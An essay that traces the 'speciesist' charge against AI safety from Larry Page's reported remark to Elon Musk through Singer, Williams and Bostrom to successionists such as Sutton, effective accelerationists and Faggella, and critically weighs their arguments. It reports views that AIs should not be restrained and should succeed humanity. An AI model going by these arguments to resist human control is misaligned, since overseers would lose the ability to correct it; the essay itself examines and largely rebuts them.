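# The "speciesist" charge against AI safety, from Larry Page to successionism

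## What Larry Page is reported to have said to Elon Musk

In the mid-2010s Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, a "speciesist" during an argument about artificial intelligence. Musk had been warning that AI might destroy humanity. Page thought this attitude was unfair to future digital minds, meaning minds that would run on computer hardware. Musk has told the story many times since, including on the witness stand in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. By then other people were making the same accusation. People who want AI developed as fast as possible, or who would be content to see it replace humanity, now make it against those who want AI slowed or steered to protect human beings. Accounts of the original exchange differ, most of all on whether Page said he would accept the end of humanity.

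Richard Ryder, a British psychologist who campaigned against experiments on animals, coined "speciesism" in a leaflet in 1970, on the model of "racism" and "sexism". The philosopher Peter Singer made the word famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he defined it as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species and against the interests of others. He argued that equal interests deserve equal consideration whoever has them. Page stretched the term to cover digital minds. A pig belongs to a different species from a human but has a brain made of the same stuff, whereas a digital mind would belong to no biological species and would differ from us in its substrate, the material it runs on.

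### The party in Napa Valley

The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) gives the fullest account by a witness in *Life 3.0*, his book on the future of AI. He had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI and other technologies, so his views were closer to Musk's than to Page's, but his portrait of Page is friendly. He says the argument took place at a party that Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley, gave in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015.

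Over dinner that evening Page and Tegmark discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, a question Page dismissed as a red herring. The debate with Musk began later, after cocktails, and went on into the early hours as more onlookers gathered. Page defended what Tegmark calls digital utopianism, the view that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome is almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. (Tegmark counts the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI researcher Richard Sutton as fellow believers.) Page held that life ought to spread through the galaxy and could only do so in digital form. He worried that "AI paranoia" would delay this, or that the military would take AI over. Musk kept pressing him for details, such as why he was so confident that digital life wouldn't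 destroy everything people care about. At times Page accused him of being "specieist", which Tegmark explains as treating some life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon and not carbon.

In this account, Page was making a forecast. Tegmark sorts opinion about human-level AI by whether it would be good for humanity, and he puts the digital utopians among those who see nothing to worry about. That view may be badly overconfident, and Musk's question addressed its weak point. But expecting AI to go well doesn't commit someone to accepting a bad outcome.

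The remark about consciousness is harder to interpret. Tegmark argues in the same book that consciousness is irrelevant to the risk from AI, since it makes no difference to a person hit by a driverless car whether the car feels anything. Page may have meant only this. If he meant that consciousness is also irrelevant to how people should treat machines, his charge of speciesism departs from Singer's, because Singer holds that only a being that can suffer or enjoy its life has interests to consider.

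Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) describe the same party in *Ego, fear and money*, an article in The New York Times. They interviewed two unnamed guests. One may have been Tegmark, so the article may not be wholly independent of his book, though it includes details he leaves out. Page, who spoke in a whisper because of a vocal cord ailment, said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines. He also said that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page insisted that his utopia was worth pursuing and finally, in frustration, called Musk a "specieist". Many of the onlookers seemed stunned, if amused, and saw the argument as another esoteric Silicon Valley party debate.

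Page comes across as colder here than in Tegmark's account. A competition has losers, and nobody in the article recalls him promising that humans would not be among them. His talk of merging suggests he expected people to end up on the winning side, at least in some altered form. The guests do not seem to have asked him what would happen to anyone who declined to merge.

*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, by the biographer Walter Isaacson (2023), also places a quarrel between the two men at a birthday party in Napa Valley, but dates it to 2013. Musk argued that without safeguards AI might replace humans and make the species irrelevant or even extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines one day became more intelligent than humans, or even more conscious, since he saw that as simply the next stage of evolution. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light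 in the universe. Page thought that was sentimental and asked why consciousness would not be just as valuable in a machine, if a machine could have it. He called Musk a "specist", and Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

In Isaacson's version, consciousness matters a good deal to Page's case, which is hard to reconcile with Tegmark's account of a dinner conversation in which consciousness is treated as a red herring. Isaacson names no witness to the scene, and he had long conversations with Musk while working on the biography, so his version may be largely Musk's.

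Tegmark is the more reliable source for the date of the party he describes. He was there, he gives the day, and his book came out two years later. The Times reporters also give July 2015. Isaacson may have placed the same evening two years too early. But he presents the quarrel as the reason Musk was dismayed to learn, at the end of 2013, that Google meant to buy the AI company DeepMind, so his order of events requires an earlier quarrel. That is quite possible, since Musk often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto and, by Isaacson's account, raised the dangers of AI almost obsessively in their late-night talks. Page also seems to have used the word "speciesist" more than once on the July night. The two men probably had this argument many times, and people who retell it may be merging several evenings into one.

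### Musk's own versions

In April 2023 Musk told Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, that the exchange took place during those late-night talks in Palo Alto. Futurism reported him as saying that Page wanted a digital superintelligence, "basically a digital god", as soon as possible. Musk said he asked how they would make sure humanity was okay, and "then he called me a speciesist". He added that there had been witnesses, but didn't name any. He also accepted the label. Fox Business's *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* quotes him telling Fox News that month, "Yes, I'm a specist, okay. You got me." As with his "pro-human" answer in Isaacson's account, he admits that he favours his own kind and sees no need to apologise for it.

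Musk added a new detail to the story three years later, when he testified in federal court in Oakland on 28 April 2026 that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all the humans. According to The Ringer (2026), Page's reply was "that will be fine as long as AI survives". By Musk's account, he called this insane, and Page then called him a speciesist "for being pro-human". Isaacson gives that phrase to Musk as a retort, but in the testimony it is Page's reason for the accusation.

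Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) has the same exchange in slightly different words, the kind of difference note-taking produces. Reporters also disagreed about the setting. The Ringer's Katie Baker, who was in the courtroom, put the conversation at Page's home. She found Musk's account so muddled that a listener new to the story might have missed its point. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, put the conversation at a meeting in 2015. TechCrunch noted in *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* that Musk had never told the story under oath before.

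None of the accounts by Tegmark, Isaacson and the Times reporters has Page saying that human extinction would be fine. He comes closest in Isaacson's book, where he asks why it would matter if machines surpassed humans. He asks this just after Musk has raised extinction, so a listener could fairly hear indifference in it. But the question, as Isaacson words it, is only about humans being surpassed, not wiped out.

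Page could have made the harsher remark in private. If he made it at his own house, the guests in Napa Valley would not have heard it, so their silence is only weak evidence against it. Musk could also have condensed years of argument into what he took Page to mean, as people tend to do with stories they have told often. Musk gave his account under oath, which makes it somewhat more credible. But he was describing a conversation at least a decade old, in a suit in which he was asking for more than $150 billion, and when he told Carlson about witnesses, he was talking about the insult. There is good evidence that Page called Musk a speciesist, but only Musk's word that Page would have accepted human extinction.

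Page appears never to have spoken publicly about the exchange. Futurism asked Google for comment in 2023 and reported no answer, and the Times reporters give his side only as others remembered it. Everything known about his view of digital minds in this dispute therefore comes from other people, most of whom disagreed with him. Thier (2023), in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*, recalls that in 2014 Page said he would sooner give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", which Page called "a worthy goal". The remark is only weak evidence that Page cared whether humanity survived, because he was praising a friend's company and could have wanted a backup for humanity while expecting machines to overtake it.

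### Did the insult lead to OpenAI?

According to Dawn, Musk told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist.'" He then reasoned that the opposite of Google would be an open-source nonprofit. Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman* reports that he grew more animated over Page than over anything else that day. He may well believe that Page's remark led to OpenAI, but the chronology fits that account poorly.

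The litigation made public many of the founders' emails, which a reader has collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk thought it "probably worth a conversation". On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan, with a first team of seven to ten people, a foundation to own the technology, and a board of five that would include Musk. Musk replied the same day, "Agree on all." The party in Napa Valley was more than three weeks later.

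So if Page first used the word at that party, it cannot be why Musk backed the plan. Musk's claim can be true only if Page insulted him earlier, either at the 2013 party Isaacson describes or on an undated night in Palo Alto. Even then, Musk gained another grievance between the insult and the founding of OpenAI, when Google bought DeepMind. Musk had invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. Isaacson writes that when Musk heard Google wanted to buy it, he and a friend tried to raise the money to stop the deal, and he spent an hour on Skype with DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him. Google announced the purchase in January 2014. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk's motives for OpenAI were both his conviction that Page's optimism was wrong and his anger at losing DeepMind.

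Musk himself gave the second motive in the same testimony. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he told the jury Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI. He expressed similar concerns in emails from the lab's first months. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That April, when a journalist asked him about Mark Zuckerberg's jibes about AI fears, he wrote that many people should share the power of AI and that no single firm or individual should control it. He gave this as the reason for founding OpenAI. Altman gave much the same reason at the trial, but with Musk as the person he had in mind. KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse reports him saying that part of the point was to keep advanced AI out of the hands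 of any one person, "no matter how good their intents are".

The insult also doesn't fully explain why OpenAI was set up as a nonprofit. On 20 November 2015, three weeks before the launch, Musk emailed Altman that the proposed structure did not seem optimal and that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders. OpenAI has since published the email in its own defence. Musk also had a reason to tell the story as he did in 2026, because his case depended on persuading the jury that OpenAI had begun as a charity with a mission to protect humanity. OpenAI's lawyer attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes" over a lost power struggle.

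The insult may not have ended the friendship. Musk called it "the last straw", and the Times reporters say the two men stopped speaking soon after the party. But Musk has also said, to Isaacson and again in court, that Page broke with him for hiring the researcher Ilya Sutskever away from Google. In that version, Page felt betrayed, and Musk told him that a rival lab would not have been necessary "if you just hadn't been so cavalier about AI safety" (quoted by Thier).

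That is probably closer to the truth than the line about the insult. Musk did not want Google to control the most powerful AI, partly because of Page's views on humanity's future, and he could say so briefly by citing the word "speciesist." The court did not have to decide whether he was right about any of this, because on 18 May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU.

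## How the charge works as an argument

Nobody who heard Page call Musk a speciesist recalls him explaining what is wrong with putting humans first. To get from that word to the conclusion that people should stop trying to control AI, one needs something like this:

1. A being's species, or the substrate its mind runs on, makes no difference in itself to how much its interests count.
2. Digital minds will have whatever does make a difference.
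3. The person accused favours humans because of species or substrate alone.
4. That preference is therefore a prejudice, like racism.
5. Humans should therefore not restrain digital minds or resist being replaced by them.

Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. For example, they can believe that digital minds might matter as much as people do and still want to stop those minds from killing anyone.

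### Species and substrate

The case against favouring one's own species is mostly Peter Singer's. In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer (1974) argued that human equality is a rule about giving people equal consideration whatever their abilities, since people in fact differ in intelligence, kindness and even their capacity for pain. If greater intelligence doesn't entitle one human to exploit another, he asked, how can it entitle humans to exploit animals? He didn't want people to treat pigs and humans identically, since a pig can't vote, but he thought a pig's pain should count as much as a person's if it is equally bad.

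He also proposed asking whether a scientist who experiments on apes would do the same to an orphaned human infant with severe and permanent brain damage who is no more aware than the ape. A scientist who would refuse is relying on species alone.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later became known for warning about superintelligent AI, extended the idea to machines. In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001), he wrote that whether a mind runs on silicon or biological tissue doesn't matter morally, provided the difference affects neither what the mind can do nor whether it is conscious. He thought "carbon-chauvinism" objectionable "on the same grounds as racism". In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is probably the best-known advocate of halting AI development to prevent human extinction, named this the principle of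 substrate non-discrimination. Two of the people who did most to make others afraid of AI had therefore endorsed the principle behind Page's insult before the party in Napa Valley.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that two beings deserve different degrees of moral consideration only if some relevant difference between them explains why. They count only psychological and social differences as directly relevant. They conclude that people would probably owe more to an AI with a humanlike mind than to a human stranger, because people would have made the AI and would be responsible for its condition.

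The British philosopher Bernard Williams disagreed with Singer's starting point. In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams (2008) accepted that humans have no special importance to the universe, but he thought nothing else does either, including the self-awareness and rationality that critics of speciesism tend to put in place of species. In his view, humans simply matter more to us. He compared this to loyalty to a people or a culture, and thought it differed from racism. Racists who have to justify themselves usually make false claims about other people's intelligence or character, whereas "it's a human being" seems to be a reason on its own. He admitted that this might only show how deep the prejudice goes.

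Williams also pointed out that animals can't argue with us, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. That would not be true of digital minds, which presumably could argue very well. He took up a similar difficulty by imagining aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They find human cultural peculiarities destabilising and mean to remove them painlessly. In a harder version of the case, the aliens study our history and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. People who have given up all loyalty to their species might have to agree. At that point, he wrote, the only question left seems to be "Which side are you on?"

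Singer replied in 2009, "I'm on the side that does what is right." *A Sensible Speciesism* (Grau, 2016) quotes the passage at length. Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could ever find no alternative to removing humanity. But if that really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he said, people should overcome their tribal instinct and accept it.

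This is consistent, but it gives Page's side very little support, because nobody has shown that the arrival of digital minds would meet such a demanding condition. Williams's position has a different weakness. He makes a good case that loyalty to one's species is an intelligible ethical idea, but he doesn't say how much such loyalty can justify, and he acknowledges the lies and violence that have often accompanied loyalty to a group.

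Substrate is less disputed. Neither the philosopher Julian Savulescu nor Grau, who defends Williams, thinks that being made of silicon is important in itself. Savulescu imagines discovering that half of all humans are made of silicon. He expects that people wouldn't much mind, and concludes that species membership can't be what matters to them. Grau also expects that people wouldn't mind, but he thinks this is only because they would still regard their silicon neighbours as human in the everyday sense.

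### Whether digital minds will have interests

Singer's argument covers only beings that can suffer or enjoy their lives. Kicking a stone along the road does not harm its interests, because it has none, but a mouse has an interest in not being tormented. Singer wrote that drawing the line at intelligence instead would be as arbitrary as drawing it at skin colour.

Singer's view is a problem for anyone who thinks machines deserve the future because they will be cleverer than us, since it implies that a superintelligence that felt nothing would have no more claim on us than a stone. If Page's "red herring" remark applied to ethics as well as to safety, he needed another basis for his accusation.

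An AI might want things without feeling anything. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, reports significant debate over whether such desires would be enough for strong claims about welfare. Shiller regards digital minds as still largely hypothetical but estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s. The estimate counts systems by outward traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, so it includes systems that may feel nothing.

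The principle of substrate non-discrimination can't show that an AI system is conscious, because it applies only to minds that are already alike in function and consciousness. Even if silicon can support a conscious mind, the systems that companies build might not be conscious. Uncertainty is still a reason for care. Most people would hesitate to hurt an animal if they thought there was a fair chance it could feel pain, and the same should go for a machine. But a fair chance that machines are conscious is a poor reason to let them replace humanity, because if they turned out not to be, there might be no conscious beings left.

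### Testing for bias

The charge that someone favours humans because of species alone is a claim about that person's reasons, which they may not know themselves. In *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, Jaquet (2025) gives the example of Buck, a white man who disrespects black people but has never thought about anyone's moral status. Buck is plainly a racist all the same. Similarly, a person who talks only about safety could be a speciesist without realising it. What the person says is less informative than a test like Singer's with the infant and the ape, which changes the species in an example to see whether the person's judgment changes too.

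Suppose Anna and Ben both want to slow AI down, and consider three futures. In the first, an AI with no consciousness kills everyone. In the second, conscious AIs conquer humanity. In the third, conscious AIs live peacefully beside humans, who lose nothing by it. Anna objects only to the first two, while Ben objects to all three.

Suppose the AIs are replaced with human beings who have the same powers, mental lives and behaviour. The unconscious AI becomes an army of sleepwalkers, and the conscious AIs become invaders and peaceful settlers from a long-lost human colony on another planet. Anna still objects to the sleepwalkers and the invaders, and is still happy to have the peaceful settlers as neighbours. Ben also objects to the sleepwalkers and the invaders, but he no longer objects to the peaceful settlers. Only their species has changed, so species must have been his reason for objecting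 to the peaceful AIs.

Ben might say that he doesn't trust AIs to stay peaceful. That is a sensible worry about real AIs, but if it were his only one, he would drop his objection and agree with Anna once he learned that the peace would last. Williams might say that Ben is showing loyalty rather than prejudice. Either way, Ben's attitude to peaceful AIs doesn't make him wrong about the extermination or the conquest. He and Anna could sign the same petition to slow AI down, and nobody could tell from the signatures which of them cared about species. Musk asked Page how they would make sure humanity was okay, and Anna could have asked the same question.

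Suppose the unconscious AI exterminated a population of conscious digital minds instead of humans. If Anna didn't care about that, the accusation would apply to her too.

There is some evidence that much of the public has a bias like Ben's. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments on how people would react to robots that seemed perfectly human. The table gives the main results, on scales from 0 to 10 except in the last experiment, which used 0 to 100.

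| Participants | What they considered | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 204 | A photograph of a person, described as a human or as an advanced robot | Comfort: human 7.01, supposed robot 5.67 (visibly artificial robots 4.30) |
| 301 | A pharmacy employee, described in the same two ways | Comfort: human 9.11, robot 5.35. Consciousness and a soul: human 8.60, robot 1.68 |
| 201 | An employee in a health shop | Service: human 6.83, robot 5.27 |
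| 200 | A robot, after a video arguing that robots could or could not have conscious minds | Comfort in a shop: "could" 5.11, "could not" 3.88 |
| 610 | A service employee; one group rated her as human before learning she was a robot | Service: human 6.44, robot 5.67, robot revealed late 5.53 |
| 519 | Robots that die in radioactive mines, robots that wear out naturally, or robots with no such description | Moral concern: mines 35.32, wearing out 49.49, no description 51.14 |

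In the health shop experiment, a statistical analysis linked the robot's lower ratings to the belief that it was not a living thing. In the experiment with the late revelation, participants had filled in a questionnaire two days earlier, with items such as "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans". Among people who knew from the start that the employee was a robot, only those who had scored fairly high on the questionnaire rated her below the human. Sixty-five percent of the sample scored that high.

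De Freitas and colleagues call this pattern speciesism, but they mostly asked how comfortable people were with shop staff, not whose interests count. Passing for human also doesn't prove that a robot is conscious, so people who doubted it may have been making a factual judgment. The mining result is harder to explain that way, because the robots were the same in every group, yet people who pictured them dying in the mines thought them less able to understand harm and felt less concern for them. People seem to play down the minds of beings they want to use. That is a good reason to worry about how owners would treat digital minds, but it has little bearing on people who would rather nobody built such minds yet.

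The experiments, on members of the public recruited online, don't show that arguments for AI safety depend on this bias. When the video persuaded people that robots could be conscious, they became more comfortable with robots but rated the threat to human safety about the same as the other group did (4.21 against 4.33). Participants also chose whether a dollar should go to a group against cruelty to robots or to the Center for the Study of Existential Risk, which the experimenters described as working to prevent humanlike robots. Of those who saw the video in favour of robot minds, 50% chose the group against cruelty, compared with 40% of those who saw the other video, a difference that could easily be chance. In any case, a biased person can have a sound argument. Whether a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, would kill people depends on its goals and abilities,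 and someone who dislikes robots may be right about both.

### The comparison with racism

"Speciesist" is a powerful word because it sounds like "racist". In 2012 the blogger Scott Alexander named a common misuse of such words the noncentral fallacy. A later post, *The Central Fallacy*, summarizes it as attacking an atypical member of a category by associating it with the typical ones. Alexander's example was a man who opposes a statue of Martin Luther King because King was a criminal. King did break the law, but he wasn't greedy and didn't prey on the innocent, which are the reasons people dislike criminals.

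For Singer, the typical speciesist eats meat from a factory farm, sacrificing an animal's most important interests to a taste for a dish. He has himself applied the word to AI only on behalf of animals. In *Speciesist bias in AI* (Hagendorff, Bossert et al., 2023), Singer and his co-authors object that a leading image collection mostly shows farm animals roaming free, although most live in crowded sheds. They also found that the texts used to train language models associate farm animals with words such as "ugly" and "primitive". They worry that AI trained on such material makes violence against animals seem normal.

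Singer says speciesists let their own species' interests override the *greater* interests of others. A person who doesn't want AI to kill everyone isn't normally doing that, because staying alive is an important interest and the digital minds in question mostly don't exist yet.

*Defending the non central fallacy*, another reply to Alexander, argues that one has to show not only that a case is untypical, but also that the accusation loses its force when spelled out. The full accusation against Anna is that wanting humanity to survive makes her like people who keep hens in cages for cheap eggs, which is hard to take seriously. But suppose a mine owner grants that his robots suffer as badly as human miners would, and sends them to die anyway because they are only robots. He does resemble those people. The charge is fair against him and anyone else who discounts a digital mind's suffering after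 admitting that it is real and just as bad as a human's.

### From equal consideration to replacement

If the mine owner reforms and gives his robots' interests the same weight as anyone's, human interests don't count for any less. A court can imprison a dangerous man without thinking that his interests matter less than other people's, and the same reasoning would allow humans to restrain a dangerous AI. An AI that killed people to make room for itself would itself be denying them equal consideration. Bostrom saw no conflict between equal consideration and protecting people. Immediately after his principle about substrate, he wrote that the interests of existing persons should guide the creation of new beings, and that nobody ought to create beings likely to harm those interests.

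An argument for replacing humanity by force needs a further premise, that it is acceptable to kill someone if a being with at least as good a life takes their place. *Taking Life* (Singer 2011) discusses this as the replaceability argument. The Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen used it to defend eating pork, arguing that there would be hardly any pigs without a demand for bacon. Singer says that utilitarians who want the greatest total happiness, including that of beings who don't yet exist, must accept the argument in principle. He adds that it could also require humans to make way for the much larger number of small animals the planet could support, unless happy people are somehow better than happy mice.

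Singer suggests that self-aware beings are not replaceable, because they want to go on living and the birth of someone else doesn't make up for frustrating that desire. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that if other people's preferences can outweigh a desire to live, new preferences created for the purpose should be able to outweigh it too. Singer answered that creating a desire just to satisfy it has no value. People don't make themselves thirsty, for example, merely because there is plenty of water. But he admits that if every desire counts as something bad until it is satisfied, it would have been better if none of us had been born, since nobody satisfies all their desires.

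So Singer doesn't entirely refute replaceability, but the dispute over it has nothing to do with species. If it is acceptable to kill people and replace them with happier digital minds, it is just as acceptable to kill them and replace them with happier people. Anyone who thinks killing people to replace them with happier people is murder can say the same about replacing them with digital minds without being a speciesist.

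The potential number of digital minds is a more serious difficulty. People could copy them cheaply, so even if each counted for no more than a human, billions of them might outweigh humanity whenever both needed the same land or energy. In *Sharing the world with digital minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2021) warn that failing to respect such minds' interests could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. They recommend reforming moral norms and institutions, and planning what kinds of digital minds to create.

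## The charge in arguments for letting AI succeed humanity

Nearly thirty years before the party in Napa Valley, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, defended something close to Page's view. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that machines would match human complexity within a century and then surpass it, leaving the human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He denied that this would be oblivion and called the resulting world "postbiological". In a 1993 article, *The Age of Robots*, he wrote that humanity would by then have produced "a worthy successor" or, seen another way, turned itself into something new. He was making a forecast and accused nobody of prejudice. But the word "children" suggests that he wanted people to accept being succeeded by machines, as parents expect their children to outlive them.

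The economist Robin Hanson based an argument on the metaphor in *AIs will be our mind children* (Quillette, 2023). He wrote that people on Earth may one day have rivals who live in space, but that it would be a mistake to feel hostile to space people now, before there are any, because they too will be our descendants. He thinks the same is true of AIs. Page made the same complaint, but Hanson doesn't use the word "speciesist".

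The comparison leaves out most of what makes parents trust their children. A child is born with human needs and feelings, and few parents have to worry that their child will kill everyone. An AI has only what its makers manage to put into it or what it picks up in training. Hanson is right that it would be odd to hate beings who don't exist yet, but the people he is arguing with mostly fear them, and it is reasonable to fear something before it exists if someone is building it.

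### Richard Sutton

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and is best known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. He both predicts that AI will succeed humanity and recommends it. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat describes a talk Sutton gave at a University of Toronto conference in 2023. Sutton said it was arrogant to presume that human goals are best, and that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. He wanted people to treat some AIs more like citizens, though not systems such as self-driving cars. He warned that AIs held in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as our "successors", and advised people not to resist their rise.

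Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who shared the stage, said there were "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is hard to accept because humans have driven many animals to extinction, often without meaning to, by hunting them or taking their land.

Sutton gave a fuller argument in September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*. It has four steps:

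1. No government or organisation has a dominant, unified view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession to AI, or to humans whom AI has augmented, is inevitable. Patel agreed with all four steps of the argument but was still worried. His position is consistent, because the steps are forecasts and none of them is about whether the result would be good. Sutton said that succession could turn out well or badly.

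The first step is also weaker than it looks. Governments with no common view of how to run the world still agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. An agreement on AI would be harder to reach, because AI is far more profitable than those chemicals, but not impossible.

Elsewhere Sutton argues that we should welcome AI because it is inevitable. In the abstract for a February 2026 lecture, *The future of AI*, he described AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, and said that in that case people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". That doesn't follow. Everyone alive today will die, but few people think this is a reason to embrace death or give up on medicine.

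His other reason for welcoming AI comes from taking "the point of view of the universe". In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. He told Patel that humans should be proud of this, and that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers. Patel replied that kinship would be little reason to welcome a successor, since the Nazis were human and people would still be alarmed at handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Patel's objection doesn't depend on species, so the charge of speciesism doesn't apply to it.

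Sutton answered that most people have little control over the future anyway, and that the present state of the world is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. Patel said that a Russian who was tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind. Sutton then came closest to calling his opponents speciesists, warning against feeling entitled to a good future because "we are here first" and asking how much control "a particular species on a particular planet" should have.

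He also thought it aggressive to insist that the future go one's own way. But people who build a superintelligence over everyone else's objections are doing that. Near the end of the interview he said that change should be voluntary and not "imposed on people". If he means this, succession needs the consent of the people it would affect, but his four steps are meant to show that it will happen with or without their consent.

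Sutton seems to have a low opinion of people's reasons for refusing. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he told a conference that same month that certain organisations and people who benefit from fear of AI had stoked it.

### Effective accelerationism

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. Its supporters want companies to develop AI as fast as possible. Verdon and an ally who calls himself Bayeslord explained the movement's thinking that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

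Verdon and Bayeslord begin with thermodynamics. Following the physicist Jeremy England, they hold that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more usable energy and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder). Living things are good at this, and intelligent ones are better. The two also count capitalism as a form of intelligence, because it sends resources to whoever can use them. They infer that the universe favours bigger and smarter civilisations, and they want to follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up.

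For that reason e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Verdon and Bayeslord expect intelligence to leave biology behind in order to reach the stars. They call it "awfully anthropocentric" to think that enhancing humans is the only moral way forward, and predict that people will come to see this view as we now see the belief that the sun goes round the Earth. "Anthropocentric" is their word for what Page called speciesist. They don't call for human extinction, and someone with no allegiance to biology could still want people to survive.

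The argument depends on the premise that whatever the universe favours is good. A reader commenting on the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body feed younger living things. Evolutionary success is no better as a guide to value. The malaria parasite has been extremely successful, but few people think we are therefore obliged to ensure its survival.

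Verdon and Bayeslord also cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. They use it to argue against regulation, which they think suppresses variety. But fitness in the theorem means only success in reproducing. And if variety is as useful as they claim, they should also be troubled by the loss of humanity, which would reduce it.

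They deal with the possibility of unconscious AI in a single sentence, writing that there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligences because conscious ones would outcompete them. They give no evidence for this, although a great deal depends on it. If consciousness used resources and machines could do without it, the competition they want to speed up would get rid of it.

### Faggella's worthy successor

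Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, thinks the purpose of AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an AI so valuable that humanity should willingly hand it the future. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and wrote about it for Vox in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

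Faggella told the audience that they could tie their moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". He said consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, a flame for which humanity is only the current torch. If AI could carry the flame further and have kinds of bliss and moral value that people can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? Musk had used nearly the same image when arguing against Page, but as a reason to protect humanity.

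Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution and ours. The biologist said only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said he was okay "on the cosmic level" with no humans surviving, since AIs have learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

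Faggella's case is better than Verdon's because it gives consciousness a central place, as Singer would. He also recommends succession, so his case doesn't require it to be inevitable. But it does require an account of what makes a successor worthy, and his argument is thin there. If the new kinds of value are beyond human imagination, people have no way to check whether a given AI has them before handing over the world. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who says he used to believe in human replacement himself, reports that Faggella speaks of "potentia", which Shapiro can only explain as "the spark of life".

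Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". This is a good answer to appeals to the universe's point of view, since as far as anyone knows the universe doesn't have one. It is less effective against Faggella, because a conscious AI would be someone too, and its life could be valuable to it.

Even if AIs' lives were better than ours, it wouldn't follow that they should replace us, because humanity could create them without dying out. A comment on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* describes an engineered forest with glowing mushrooms, no ticks, and bears that never attack anyone. The commenter would love such a forest but wouldn't want it to replace all the others.

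### How many people agree

At the symposium, Faggella told Brad Carson, a former congressman who wanted AI to remain a tool, that he was "in probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Samuel nevertheless denies that successionism is fringe, because the attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy. Her argument is about influence, and attending a symposium doesn't prove that someone agrees with the host.

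David Price described the same circle in October 2025, in a Wall Street Journal essay on what he called "cheerful apocalyptics". In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier said that believers regard other people as infected with a "reprehensible mind virus" that makes them favour people over AI, which is the charge of speciesism in cruder language. He thought few people hold this belief, but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence".

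No formal survey seems to have measured how many people want AI to succeed humanity. The closest is *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which asked AI researchers and the public about machine feelings, including whether an AI could ever suffer. Its results don't measure support for succession, because people can expect AIs to suffer without wanting to be replaced by them.

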